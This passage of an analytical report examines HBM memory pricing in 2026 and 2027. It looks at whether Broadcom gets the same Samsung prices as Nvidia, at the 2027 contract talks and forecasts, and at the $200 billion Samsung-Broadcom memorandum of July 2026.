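SemiAnalysis derives such estimates from a commercial database. Its *Memory Model* describes how the firm counts the wafers each factory can process, works out how many good chips each wafer yields, and estimates costs from the size and design of the chips. The firm then estimates margins from these costs and observed average selling prices, and tracks HBM prices by generation and supplier. This is a sound way to estimate what a memory maker earns on an average chip, but SemiAnalysis cannot work out one customer's discount from average prices. It would need information from somebody who knows the contracts, and its description of the model mentions no such source, so the finding is an informed estimate.

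It also concerns DRAM in general. Hyperscalers buy mostly ordinary server memory, so a comparison with them is better evidence of what Nvidia pays for LPDDR5 than of what it pays for HBM. Tom's Hardware extends the conclusion to HBM, reasoning that Nvidia buys so much of both, and notes that AMD does not get the same terms. The HBM4 negotiations support this only weakly, because Nvidia agreed to a 57% increase from one supplier and the other then asked for even more.

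Timing may account for much of the advantage. Zuhair's *Hyperscalers Are ‘Scratching Their Heads’ with Rising Memory Costs* connects Nvidia's preferred status with Huang's remark that the company foresaw the demand and signed extensive supply contracts before others did. The effect of signing early could be large. HBM4 takes nearly four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so the silicon in a 36-gigabyte stack could have made up to 144 gigabytes of LPDDR5. At $10 a gigabyte, that memory would sell for $1,440. A $550 stack that looked expensive in November 2025 therefore looked cheap by April 2026, even though most LPDDR5 sells under contract for less than the open-market price.

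Broadcom gets this benefit from matching Nvidia's price in October 2026 only if Samsung gives it the older contract price. If the match applies to new deliveries, Broadcom pays whatever price Nvidia negotiates next. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) expected HBM contract prices to rise by more than 50% in 2027.

### The partnership with SK Group

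Nvidia has closer ties to SK hynix than to Samsung. On June 7, 2026, it announced a multiyear partnership with SK hynix to develop memory for Nvidia's servers, personal computers and robots (NVIDIA, 2026). The agreement also covers supply, because new generations of memory take years to develop and require expensive factories.

On July 24, Nvidia and SK Group, the conglomerate that owns SK hynix, announced plans worth more than $500 billion and signed letters of intent, according to NVIDIA (2026). SK Telecom, another SK Group company, would build a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and the first part would open in 2027. SK hynix would provide Nvidia with a "stable supply" of next-generation memory, including HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* confirms that the total includes the June agreement, the data centre and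 later expansions.

The disclosed $500 billion covers payments in both directions, as Nvidia would pay SK hynix for memory and SK Telecom would pay for Nvidia's systems. It is therefore not the value of a memory order, though TrendForce came close to treating it as one when it described a supply agreement "potentially valued at up to $500 billion". The companies did not disclose the memory price, the quantity or how the total would be divided, and a letter of intent usually leaves such terms for a later contract.

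The partnership probably gives Nvidia priority for much of SK hynix's output, perhaps at lower prices. SK hynix's results for the second quarter of 2026 missed forecasts, and analysts told Reuters this was partly because it had held back on raising prices, particularly for customers with long-term agreements. One said Samsung had raised prices more aggressively. Their comments cover all of SK hynix's memory, so they are only indirect evidence about HBM. Still, like the $550 and $700 reports, they suggest that Nvidia probably gets its best terms from SK hynix, while Broadcom reportedly matched the terms Nvidia gets from Samsung.

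Nvidia was also keeping Samsung involved. The head of Samsung's chip division said in June that he had discussed the next two generations of memory, HBM4E and HBM5, with Huang. Reuters' *Samsung, Broadcom sign $200b AI chip deal* (2026) mentions those talks in its report on Samsung's memorandum with Broadcom, which Samsung announced a day after the SK Group deal.

### Speed grades and custom memory

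Even an exact price for Nvidia's HBM4 would not necessarily apply to Broadcom, because Nvidia reportedly buys more than one grade. Finished stacks vary in top speed. Asia Business Daily describes a "dual bin" plan under which Nvidia would take a top grade running at 11.7 gigabits a second or more per connection and a second grade in the 10-gigabit range. Both exceed the 8 gigabits the industry standard requires. If Nvidia accepted only the top grade, it could not get enough memory for Rubin.

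The second grade transfers about 2.6 terabytes a second per stack, roughly 15% less than the top grade. The newspaper expected it to be cheaper but gave no price. The $700 figure is for Samsung's fast product, so different grades might explain some of the gap between the $500 and $700 reports, although none of the reports makes that connection. A buyer whose processor runs well with slower memory would waste money by paying Nvidia's top-grade price.

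In August 2026 Nvidia announced that it would offer its custom HBM, called NVHBM, to partners and use the same technology in its own future GPUs. NVHBM moves the memory controller, the circuit that directs the reading and writing of data, from its normal place on the AI processor into the base die, which frees room on the processor for arithmetic. Nvidia promises up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% lower memory power than standard HBM4E, according to 郑 (2026), in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM*. The memory layers above the base die remain ordinary DRAM. Weng (2026), in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, therefore sees it as an extension of existing custom HBM, and as an attempt by Nvidia to set the memory design for other companies' AI chips. Amir reports that only one outside customer has agreed to be named so far, and it has not specified a chip.

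Nvidia reportedly wants all three memory makers to have TSMC produce the base die on its 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in use. In October the *Seoul Economic Daily*, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that Samsung had agreed, which would be the first time it has worked with TSMC to make HBM. Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Samsung will still make its own base dies for standard HBM and for other customers' custom versions, and might make some of Nvidia's if TSMC runs short of capacity. Samsung told 郑 that it does not comment on customer matters.

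If the report is right, Samsung will have to pay TSMC for the base die in every NVHBM stack it makes for Nvidia. The same kind of expense accounted for most of SK hynix's 30% cost increase on HBM4. Samsung will not have this expense on Broadcom's stacks as long as it makes their base dies in its own factories. At an equal price, Samsung would then earn more on each stack it sold to Broadcom, so Broadcom would be getting a worse deal than Nvidia.

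## Samsung's price negotiations for 2027

HBM makers and their largest customers usually settle prices once a year for the following year. Talks over 2027 prices began in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung had finished its talks by late October. MPAK's article appeared on October 3, so the Broadcom price it reported may be a result of this round rather than a special arrangement. In that case, the price would be high as well as equal to Nvidia's, because the makers entered the talks seeking large increases.

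### From stalled talks to sold out

On June 9, TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) reported that the two sides had reached no agreement because suppliers wanted such large price increases. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported on August 17 that the talks were still stuck, with Samsung and Micron pressing for steep increases. Eight days later, Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* reported that Samsung was in the final stage of its negotiations. Samsung may have been ahead of the other makers, or one of the two August accounts may have been out of date.

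Samsung said on its October 29 earnings call that it had completed its 2027 HBM price talks at its target prices and sold its entire supply for the year, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*, an article on the Korean site iNews24. Customers were still asking for more HBM.

This is the closest thing to confirmation of MPAK's story. Any company with an order for Samsung's 2027 HBM had a price by October 29, and Broadcom was very probably one of them, since its $200 billion memorandum with Samsung covers HBM4 and later generations. But Samsung named no customers, gave no prices, and did not say whether large buyers pay the same. According to Money Today, Samsung planned to consider each customer's requirements when setting prices, which suggests that prices vary. But Money Today also reported that Samsung was selling aggressively to gain market share, which would be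 a reason to offer a customer of Broadcom's size good terms.

### Why ordinary DRAM pulls up the price of HBM

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, so a maker compares what each would earn per wafer. In *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), TrendForce expected HBM to take 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but to supply only 9% of the memory. The other 78% of wafers would supply 91%, so an ordinary wafer would yield about 2.9 times as much memory as an HBM wafer.

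Suppose, in round numbers, that a wafer yields 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM. TrendForce puts the average HBM price in 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit, or $13.36 per gigabyte. The two ordinary DRAM prices in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary DRAM at $3 per GB | Ordinary DRAM at $8 per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from a wafer of ordinary DRAM | $9,000 | $24,000 |
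| Revenue from a wafer of HBM at $13.36 per GB | $13,360 | $13,360 |
| HBM price that would earn as much as ordinary DRAM | $9 per GB | $24 per GB |

The maker earns almost 50% more from HBM than from ordinary DRAM when ordinary DRAM sells for $3 a gigabyte. If that price rises to $8, the maker gives up $10,640 on every wafer it uses for HBM, and a customer who wants that wafer must offer at least $24 a gigabyte. The actual minimum is higher because stacking costs money and HBM4 uses even more silicon per gigabyte.

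I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that HBM3E once cost four to five times as much as server DRAM, and that TrendForce expected the gap to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026. Because HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, that change would take it from earning more revenue per wafer than server DRAM to earning less. TrendForce calculated that HBM had fallen below standard server memory in both revenue and profit per wafer by the first quarter of 2026.

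HBM prices could not catch up during the year because makers had already fixed them. Buyers had more bargaining power when the early 2026 contracts for HBM3E were signed, and obtained prices well below those of 2025. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) also attributes the lower prices to the entry of a new supplier, probably Samsung, which was then discounting its HBM3E to win back Nvidia. The 2027 round was the makers' first chance to correct prices they had agreed before the shortage.

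The memory makers' threat to make less HBM worked without much follow-through. TrendForce expected them to raise HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 30% by the end of 2027, which would make sense only if they expected customers to accept higher prices.

### How large the increase turned out to be

On June 2 TrendForce forecast that HBM contract prices would rise to several times their 2026 level, but it gave no exact figure. Besides the wafer comparison, it cited growing demand, as Nvidia's Rubin Ultra would need 384 gigabytes per processor and Google and others would deploy more custom chips. In July, memory industry sources expected prices to more than double, according to *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026).

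Goldman Sachs was much more cautious, forecasting $17 per gigabyte for 2027, an increase of 44%, as Money Today reported in August. On September 29, TrendForce raised its forecast for the average HBM price to an increase of 121% (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). In November it told an audience in Seoul that the average would rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). That is $29.60 per gigabyte, or $1,066 for a 36-gigabyte stack, compared with $481 in 2026. At Goldman's price, the same stack would cost $612.

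Goldman expected customers to spend $116 billion on HBM in 2027. At TrendForce's price, the same quantity would cost about $202 billion.

TrendForce's "severalfold" increase thus became a little over twofold. Even that overstates the increase for any single product, because the average also rises as customers switch from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4. TrendForce put HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $864 to $1,584 for a 36-gigabyte stack. Nvidia reportedly paid or was asked for $550 to $700 in 2026, so the price of HBM4 could rise by as little as 23% or almost triple. The 2027 figures are all forecasts, and no contract price for that year has become public. Samsung said it achieved its target but did not disclose what the target was.

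In its published forecast, TrendForce does not explain whether the HBM4 price range reflects differences in speed, supplier or customer. If it mostly reflects differences between customers, getting Nvidia's price could be worth several hundred dollars a stack to Broadcom. If it mostly reflects differences in speed, Broadcom could match Nvidia's price for one grade and still be paying the going rate.

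Broadcom could pay the same price as Nvidia and still face a much larger memory bill. If Nvidia's price rises by 122%, as TrendForce forecasts for the average price, Broadcom would pay 85% more than before, even if it had previously paid 20% more than Nvidia.

According to TrendForce, designers of GPUs and custom chips were responding to rising HBM prices by considering less memory per processor, particularly stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. An 8-layer stack costs less in total and leaves more DRAM for other stacks, but TrendForce expected it to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte because fewer layers share the cost of the base die. At the midpoint of that range, a 24-gigabyte stack would cost about $817. TrendForce thought these changes would reduce some chip costs but not reverse the rise in HBM prices.

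Strained budgets may be a stronger limit. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that memory would rise from 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expected their total capital spending to grow by half, so their memory spending would more than double. The 2026 share is uncertain, since SemiAnalysis had put it at about 30%, but such rapid growth would give every customer a reason to buy less.

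### Samsung's five-year contracts

Alongside the yearly HBM talks, Samsung has been signing long-term agreements for memory in general. It described their terms on its July 30 earnings call, and 华尔街见闻 published a translated transcript. The agreements have a basic term of five years, and each year the two sides can add another year, which keeps about five years remaining. Customers make large advance payments, spread over the life of the contract. A minimum price for mainstream products protects Samsung if the market falls.

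Samsung kept the size of the payments confidential, and accounts of them differ. According to the transcript, Samsung had received about a quarter of the advance payments customers had promised. *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약* (권, 2026) instead reports that advance payments covered about 25% of the contracted volume. On a hypothetical $100 billion contract with $20 billion payable in advance, Samsung would hold $5 billion by the first account and $25 billion by the second. The transcript is probably right, since it is closer to Samsung's own words.

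Nobody has published a price or a pricing formula from these contracts. Samsung offered customers a small discount for committing, according to the title of Zuhair's June article, *Samsung Is Luring Customers With a “Slight Discount” Into Five-Year Contracts*. TrendForce noted in July that long-term agreements with several American cloud companies limited how much suppliers could raise those customers' server DRAM prices. Samsung's transcript refers to DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage, but doesn't explain how the contracts treat HBM. Because HBM makers set prices yearly, a five-year contract may guarantee Broadcom's quantity while the price is renegotiated each year. MPAK's "same price as Nvidia" could then apply only to 2027.

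By July Samsung had signed with the five largest data-centre operators and was close to agreements with five other customers. By the October call it had signed with ten customers and was negotiating with ten more, including makers of phones, cars and network equipment. Broadcom doesn't operate large data centres, so it was presumably not among the first five. It could be among the five that signed later or the ten still negotiating. Its July memorandum only opened contract talks, so it is consistent with either possibility.

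### The source of the 70% figure

The August Wccftech report that put HBM under long-term agreements at a fifth of the spot price also said that Samsung had committed 70% of its memory capacity through 2031. Unlike the claim about Broadcom, both figures can be traced to a source. TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) attributes them to the *Seoul Economic Daily*, which named Nvidia, Microsoft and Google among the customers. *三星70%产能，锁定到2031年* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, adds that the spot prices came from MegaGrid Supply, a memory market research firm.

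The 70% figure overstates the share of output Samsung had committed by August. In July, Samsung said it planned to allocate 60 to 70% of capacity to long-term contracts and would easily reach that share once it completed the agreements it was negotiating. In October, it still called 60 to 70% a target for 2030, though one it was approaching.

The arithmetic behind the price comparison is sounder, but the comparison relies on a thin market. MegaGrid Supply put the spot price of a 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack at $2,100, or about 2.87 million won. That is four to nearly six times the contract price of 500,000 to 700,000 won, or $366 to $512 at the same exchange rate. But a desperate buyer might pay $2,100 per stack only for a small lot. A company that needed a million stacks could not buy them at that price, and probably not at any other.

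The contract price may be more useful because today's TPUs use HBM3E, and a range of $366 to $512 is a more recent guide to their memory cost than the $245 Samsung reportedly charged in late 2025. If both figures are right, Samsung's old discount had disappeared before MPAK wrote about Broadcom.

### What a secured price and quantity are worth

When prices are rising quickly, the date on which a buyer fixes its price can matter more than the discount it gets. For example, if two companies both pay $481 a stack in 2026 and the market price rises to $1,066 in 2027, a company that had already fixed its 2027 price at $481 still pays that amount, while one with a permanent 10% discount on the market price pays $959. Nobody has reported that Broadcom fixed its price before the increase. If Broadcom got its price in the 2027 round, it is protected against further rises during 2027, but its price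 already includes the large increase.

The quantity a buyer receives can matter even more than the price. The *Seoul Economic Daily* reported that even the biggest technology companies were not receiving everything their contracts promised. Nvidia was also short of the low-power DRAM it uses beside its server processors. TrendForce estimated in June that the major suppliers could meet only about 60% of Nvidia's needs for this memory.

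Suppose a company needs 100 HBM3E stacks. If it receives all of them at a contract price of $440, it pays $44,000. If it negotiates a 10% discount but receives only 80 stacks, it pays $31,680 for those and $42,000 for the other 20 at a spot price of $2,100 each. The total is $73,680, or 67% more. If no stacks are available on the spot market, the company is worse off, because a processor designed for eight stacks cannot ship with seven. The shortage then ties up money in finished processors and delays revenue from complete systems.

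Samsung expects supply to remain short. It told investors in July that a new factory takes more than three years to reach production, that significant extra supply was unlikely before 2028, and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026. In October it extended the forecast through 2028. It also said that HBM4E and HBM5 use larger chips than their predecessors and take more processing steps, which limits how many a factory can make. Samsung benefits when customers believe this, because it leads them to sign long contracts. But Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments suggest that at least one well-informed buyer agrees.

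### The argument that prices are close to their peak

Shawn Kim, Morgan Stanley's head of technology research for Asia and Europe, and colleagues were less optimistic about the memory makers. 华尔街见闻 reported that they argued on July 6, 2026 that the industry was approaching its "peak rate of change". They expected prices to keep rising, but more slowly, and thought the strongest growth was over. They still expected earnings to grow by 35 to 40% in 2027.

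Two weeks later Kim went further and predicted that memory contract prices would peak in the fourth quarter of 2026. 赵's *大摩警告：AI存储狂欢接近拐点，内存价格或于四季度见顶* sets out the evidence. A measure of analysts' net upward revisions to profit forecasts had fallen from 92% to 77%. Stocks of unsold DRAM and flash memory had also risen, mainly at companies that assemble memory modules. Kim expected a longer cycle rather than a collapse, with HBM supply still tight. Joseph Moore, another Morgan Stanley analyst, warned at the same time that the cycle could produce false alarms that frighten investors, according to TechNews' *大摩喊記憶體遭錯殺 SK 海力士、三星、美光回神* (2026).

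Wccftech's *Peak DRAM Prices In Sight* drew a similar conclusion from the long-term contracts, arguing that Samsung and SK hynix would have little reason to lock in current prices if they expected much higher ones. The argument has some merit, but a memory maker may also accept a lower price in exchange for certainty, particularly if the contract includes a price floor and cash in advance.

Later figures support Kim's prediction of a slowdown more than the predicted date of the peak. DRAM contract prices rose 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in 格隆汇's *2000亿美元大单！三星绑定博通造“芯* (2026). TrendForce expected a rise of only 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported that in mid-November TrendForce forecast further rises of 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the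 second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Counterpoint expected smaller increases and stable prices from about the middle of the year. Under both forecasts, prices peak in 2027, at least a quarter later than Kim predicted.

However, the forecasts have been moving closer to Kim's view. By December 2, the expected price rise for the first quarter had fallen to 3 to 8%, according to 中财网's *HBM爆发驱动存储涨价 DRAM紧缺延续至2027年* (2026). A week earlier, TrendForce had lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026, and said prices might level off in the second half, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

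Samsung's shares fell 5% on October 29, according to a headline on 이데일리's *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃* (2026) page. The company had just reported a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, but at the start of September analysts had expected about 116 trillion. The shortfall is poor evidence of weaker memory demand, because exchange rates reduced Samsung's profit by about 10 trillion won from the previous quarter, according to a transcript of the October call.

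If ordinary DRAM prices peaked and fell, HBM customers would not benefit until the 2028 round, because they have already agreed their 2027 prices. Cheaper ordinary DRAM would then help them negotiate lower HBM prices. If ordinary DRAM cost $6 a gigabyte, a maker would earn the same revenue per wafer from HBM at $18 a gigabyte, well below the $29.60 that TrendForce expects for 2027. A customer that had fixed $29.60 for five years would then be overpaying by $418 on every 36-gigabyte stack.

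Such a customer might try to renegotiate. Morgan Stanley noted that in earlier cycles, buyers either reopened their long-term contracts or ended up with stock they did not need. Large advance payments make both outcomes more expensive this time. Matching Nvidia's price would help Broadcom in a falling market only if Nvidia obtained a reduction from Samsung and Broadcom's contract entitled it to the same reduction.

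## Broadcom's agreements with Samsung, December 2025 to July 2026

Neither Broadcom nor Samsung has published a supply contract, so nobody outside the two companies knows whether Broadcom is entitled to any price reduction Nvidia gets. The public record consists of press reports from December 2025, a statement by Hock Tan in March 2026 and the memorandum the companies signed in July. These sources contain no dollar prices, but they show that Broadcom was already one of Samsung's biggest HBM customers when MPAK's article appeared.

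### A large customer already

Samsung supplied more than 60% of the HBM for Google's TPUs in 2025, with Broadcom as the buyer, according to industry sources cited by the Korean newspaper Hankyung and relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Supplies 60%+ of Google TPU HBM3E* (2025). SK hynix dominated these orders in the first half of the year, and Samsung overtook it in the second after redesigning its DRAM to fix a heat problem. Two days later, TrendForce's *Samsung HBM4 Reportedly Beats Expectations in Broadcom Test* (2025) relayed a lower estimate from another Korean outlet, Chosun Biz, that the two companies supplied similar amounts, with Samsung perhaps slightly ahead.

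Chosun Biz also attributed Samsung's gains to its offer of larger volumes at lower prices than SK hynix offered Broadcom. This is the best available clue to what Broadcom paid before October 2026, and Samsung was offering Nvidia a similar discount at the time. Samsung passed Nvidia's HBM3E tests only in late September 2025, and Hankyung's sources said it remained focused on Broadcom even then. Broadcom therefore probably bought more HBM from Samsung than Nvidia did for most of 2025. Samsung had little reason to charge its bigger customer more, so Broadcom and Nvidia may have paid similar prices a year before MPAK reported it.

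Most of the stacks Samsung sold for TPUs in 2025 had eight layers. That fits Ironwood, whose 192 gigabytes equal eight 24-gigabyte stacks. TPU 8i needs twelve-layer, 36-gigabyte stacks, so even at the same price per gigabyte, Broadcom would have paid 50% more per stack for TPU 8i than for Ironwood.

### Broadcom's tests of HBM4

Samsung's HBM4 reportedly did well in Broadcom's tests. In early December 2025, Chosun Biz's sources said it had exceeded Broadcom's initial performance targets. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics HBM4 Passes Broadcom Validation* described a more demanding system-in-package test at the end of the month. Engineers combine the memory with the AI chip in a single package and check its speed and stability under realistic conditions. This is practically the last check before mass production, and the customer uses the result to decide whose memory to buy.

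Samsung's stacks reportedly ran at about 11.5 gigabits a second per connection, faster than any competitor's, and also scored better on heat control. At that speed, a stack with 2,048 connections transfers about 2.9 terabytes a second, nearly 50% more than the HBM4 standard requires. Nvidia's top grade is only slightly faster, at 11.7 gigabits. Samsung could therefore have sold both customers much the same HBM4 stack, which would make their prices directly comparable. However, the test does not show which speed Broadcom ordered, and a chip that runs well on slower memory doesn't need the fastest grade.

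Both Korean reports expected the memory to go into Google's eighth-generation TPU, but both versions of that chip use HBM3E. Google's bandwidth figure for TPU 8i supports this. If the chip has eight stacks, each supplies about 1,075 gigabytes a second, roughly half of what standard HBM4 provides. Google may have changed its plans, or the Korean sources may have misunderstood them. Broadcom could also have been testing HBM4 for a later TPU or for another customer, such as Meta. A good price for HBM4 would not make Google's current TPUs cheaper.

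### The December deal that Samsung denied

Tan reportedly travelled to South Korea to meet Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, and sign an HBM4 supply deal. SamMobile, citing a Korean report, wrote in early December that Tan had asked Samsung to guarantee supply through 2028. Samsung confirmed deliveries only for 2026 and agreed to discuss 2027 and 2028 later.

Even one year would have been a big commitment. Besides giving Broadcom half of its HBM4, Samsung was to supply three times as much HBM for TPUs as before. An industry expert quoted by Chosun Biz expected the amount to more than double. If Google's TPUs used 100 units of HBM in 2025 and Samsung supplied 50 to 60 of them, doubling its deliveries would bring them to 100 to 120 units, at least as much as all makers together supplied in 2025. Tripling them would bring them to 150 to 180 units.

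Samsung told SamMobile that the article "is based on speculation and rumors and is not factual." Fan and Chen covered the same visit for the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES in *Broadcom CEO visits South Korea as Samsung HBM4 reportedly obtains Google TPU*, and Samsung denied that report too. Neither denial specifies which parts were wrong, but SamMobile was wrong at least in writing that HBM4 would go into Ironwood, which uses HBM3E.

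The one-year limit is plausible because memory prices were rising quickly in December 2025, and Samsung could expect to sell its 2027 and 2028 output for more if it waited. But the deal remains an anonymous claim that one of the two parties denied. The claim about half of Samsung's HBM4 is especially doubtful because Google's 2026 chips turned out not to need any HBM4.

### What Broadcom had secured by March 2026

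Three months later, Tan told investors that Broadcom had "fully secured" its HBM, wafers and substrates for 2026 through 2028. Tan had reportedly asked Samsung to cover the same three years, but Samsung had reportedly agreed to only one.

The two accounts are compatible, because Tan did not name the suppliers. Samsung may have agreed to the later years during the winter, or SK hynix may have filled the gap. On February 6, SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won met Tan at Broadcom's headquarters in California. SK hynix reported that they discussed the medium- and long-term memory market and supply strategies. They also agreed to consider SK hynix's memory early in Broadcom's chip design process. SK hynix did not announce an order, but the meeting shows that Broadcom was still building a relationship with a second supplier, which would help it bargain with Samsung.

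"Secured capacity" does not necessarily include a price. With yearly price talks, Broadcom could have had a promise of memory for 2028 without knowing what it would cost.

Broadcom's needs also grew after March. That month, CRN reported Tan saying that the company had secured the supplies for more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027, and that Anthropic would need more than 3 gigawatts of TPU computing that year. By September, Tan's figure for Anthropic was 5 gigawatts, and he described supplies as uncertain. Enough memory for the March plan could easily have been too little for the September one. Broadcom therefore had good reason to ask Samsung for more in July, even if Tan's March statements were accurate.

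### The memorandum of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, Tan and Han Jin-man, the head of Samsung's foundry business, signed an MOU at an AI summit in San Francisco. In Samsung's announcement, the most authoritative source on the MOU's contents, the signing is the only completed step, and everything else is a plan or an expectation.

| Subject | What Samsung announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
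| Total value | the companies "expect" more than $200 billion through 2030 | how much Broadcom must buy, and whether existing orders count |
| Memory | the companies "plan to pursue" cooperation on supplying HBM and other memory for Broadcom's AI chips | price, quantity and delivery dates |
| Foundry | cooperation on 2-nanometre and smaller processes for Broadcom products, including wireless communications chips | the number of wafers, and whether Samsung will make any AI processors |
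| Packaging | an expected extension to methods for combining several chips in one package | which products will use them, and when |

Samsung was already supplying Broadcom, and the announcement uses the word "expand," so the $200 billion may include business the two had arranged earlier. In the extreme case, if Samsung had already agreed to supply everything for 2026 through 2028, the MOU would add only 2029 and 2030, or $80 billion of new business at an even $40 billion a year.

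The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* correctly noted that the MOU was not binding, but also called it a "$200 billion customer commitment". Kim (2026) went further in the Bloomberg story *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*, reporting that Samsung had "won a contract". Kim also wrote that the pact would focus on Samsung's 2-nanometre technology, although memory probably accounts for nearly all the money.

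Accounts of the foundry work also differ. Yang reported for Reuters, in *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*, that Samsung would make Broadcom's next communications chips. 박 reported that it would make AI chips as well. Financial News' *Samsung’s unmatched strength in memory, foundry and packaging keeps winning new orders* (2026) said Samsung would probably make Broadcom's next AI chips at its Pyeongtaek site in South Korea. Samsung's English announcement clearly supports only the claim about communications chips. TSMC could therefore keep making every TPU processor even if Samsung did all the foundry work that the announcement specifies.

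Financial News cited Samsung as saying that the memory would include HBM4 and HBM4E. It also reported industry speculation that a large firm order was imminent and that memory supply would begin soon. Samsung had been shipping HBM3E for TPUs since at least 2025, so the supply yet to begin was presumably HBM4 and HBM4E. According to the December reports, Broadcom would get half of Samsung's 2026 output, but it cannot have received much of that if HBM4 deliveries had still not started in late July.

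South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, attended the signing, and The Next Web put the chip deals announced around the summit at roughly $950 billion. That total consists of Samsung's $200 billion and the $750 billion in memory partnerships that SK hynix signed with Nvidia and others. Both governments and companies had an interest in a large total, and an MOU let Samsung and Broadcom announce a large figure without committing to reach it.

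### What $200 billion means in a year

JPMorgan estimated that memory would make up 90 to 95% of Broadcom's purchases, which implies an average of $36 to $38 billion of memory and $2 to $4 billion of foundry work a year from 2026 through 2030. More than half of 2026 had passed when the companies signed. If the agreement counts only deliveries after signing, the memory average rises to roughly $40 to $42 billion a year.

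Broadcom is unlikely to spread its memory purchases evenly, because it expects its AI business to grow quickly. If the purchases rose by 30% a year and totalled $180 billion, it would buy about $20 billion in 2026, $26 billion in 2027 and $57 billion in 2030. The 30% rate is only an illustration, but it shows why the average is a poor guide to 2027, the year for which MPAK predicted huge TPU sales.

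The average of $36 to $38 billion would also be nearly a third of the $116 billion that Goldman Sachs expected all customers to spend on HBM in 2027. Broadcom is unlikely to buy that much from Samsung alone while Nvidia is buying far more HBM than anyone else. At TrendForce's higher price forecast, the same market would be worth about $202 billion, and Broadcom's share would be a more plausible 18 to 19%. So the $200 billion probably depends on high memory prices, a steep increase in purchases after 2027, or both. It may also include a good deal of ordinary DRAM, since the announcement covers memory in general.

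The number of processors Broadcom could equip for a given sum depends on the price of memory. If it spent $37 billion a year entirely on 36-gigabyte HBM stacks and used eight in each processor, it could equip roughly 9.6 million processors at TrendForce's average 2026 price of about $481 a stack, but only 4.3 million at the 2027 forecast of $1,066. An estimate of TPU volumes based on the $200 billion could therefore be wrong by a factor of two because of price alone. More memory in each processor would reduce the number further, and the bank Citi expects custom AI chips to need more HBM as they advance, according to 박.

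### What each company gains

Samsung gains a second very large customer for HBM4. It has perhaps 30% of Nvidia's orders, so it needs another buyer for its best memory, and JPMorgan expects it to remain a main HBM supplier to Broadcom. Broadcom was already a Samsung customer, although 박 described the deal as winning a new large one. Samsung lacked a multi-year commitment, which would make it safer to build factories.

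The foundry work is a small part of the total but would matter a lot to Samsung's foundry, which has long lost money, according to Financial News. The Next Web put the foundry's market share at about 7% and said it had struggled to produce enough working chips with its 2-nanometre process. JPMorgan's split implies $10 to $20 billion of foundry orders over five years, comparable with Samsung's $16.5 billion contract from 2025 to make chips for Tesla. That may be why the head of the foundry business signed an agreement that is mostly about memory.

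Samsung's sales argument is that it can provide memory, manufacturing and packaging together. A customer that buys an AI processor from TSMC must get HBM from another company and have the two joined, and the suppliers may dispute who caused any defect in the finished package. If Samsung supplies every part, it is responsible for all of them. 박 reported that Samsung also hopes to shorten development by connecting the steps from design to packaging. Financial News noted that rivals focusing only on memory cannot offer this combination. The drawback for Broadcom is that trouble at Samsung would delay both the memory and the processor.

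Broadcom mainly gains supply. Tan told analysts in March that Broadcom's customer relationships last because it can guarantee wafers, HBM and substrates during a shortage. Broadcom signs multi-year supply agreements with its customers, so it needs similar promises from its own suppliers. The guarantee has become more important because Google now buys HBM itself for some chips and has taken on MediaTek as a second design partner. Anthropic also signed supply agreements with Samsung and SK hynix around the July summit, The Next Web reported. If these cover HBM for TPUs, Anthropic, Broadcom's largest prospective customer, will depend less on Broadcom for memory.

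Samsung's foundry also gives Broadcom an alternative to TSMC, which, according to The Next Web, controls more than 90% of the most advanced chip production. Even if Broadcom moves only its communications chips, it will be less exposed to TSMC's capacity shortage.

### Whether equal prices were part of the bargain

It is reasonable to infer a connection between the July MOU and the price MPAK reported in October, but no published source links them. Samsung did not mention memory prices or Nvidia in its announcement.

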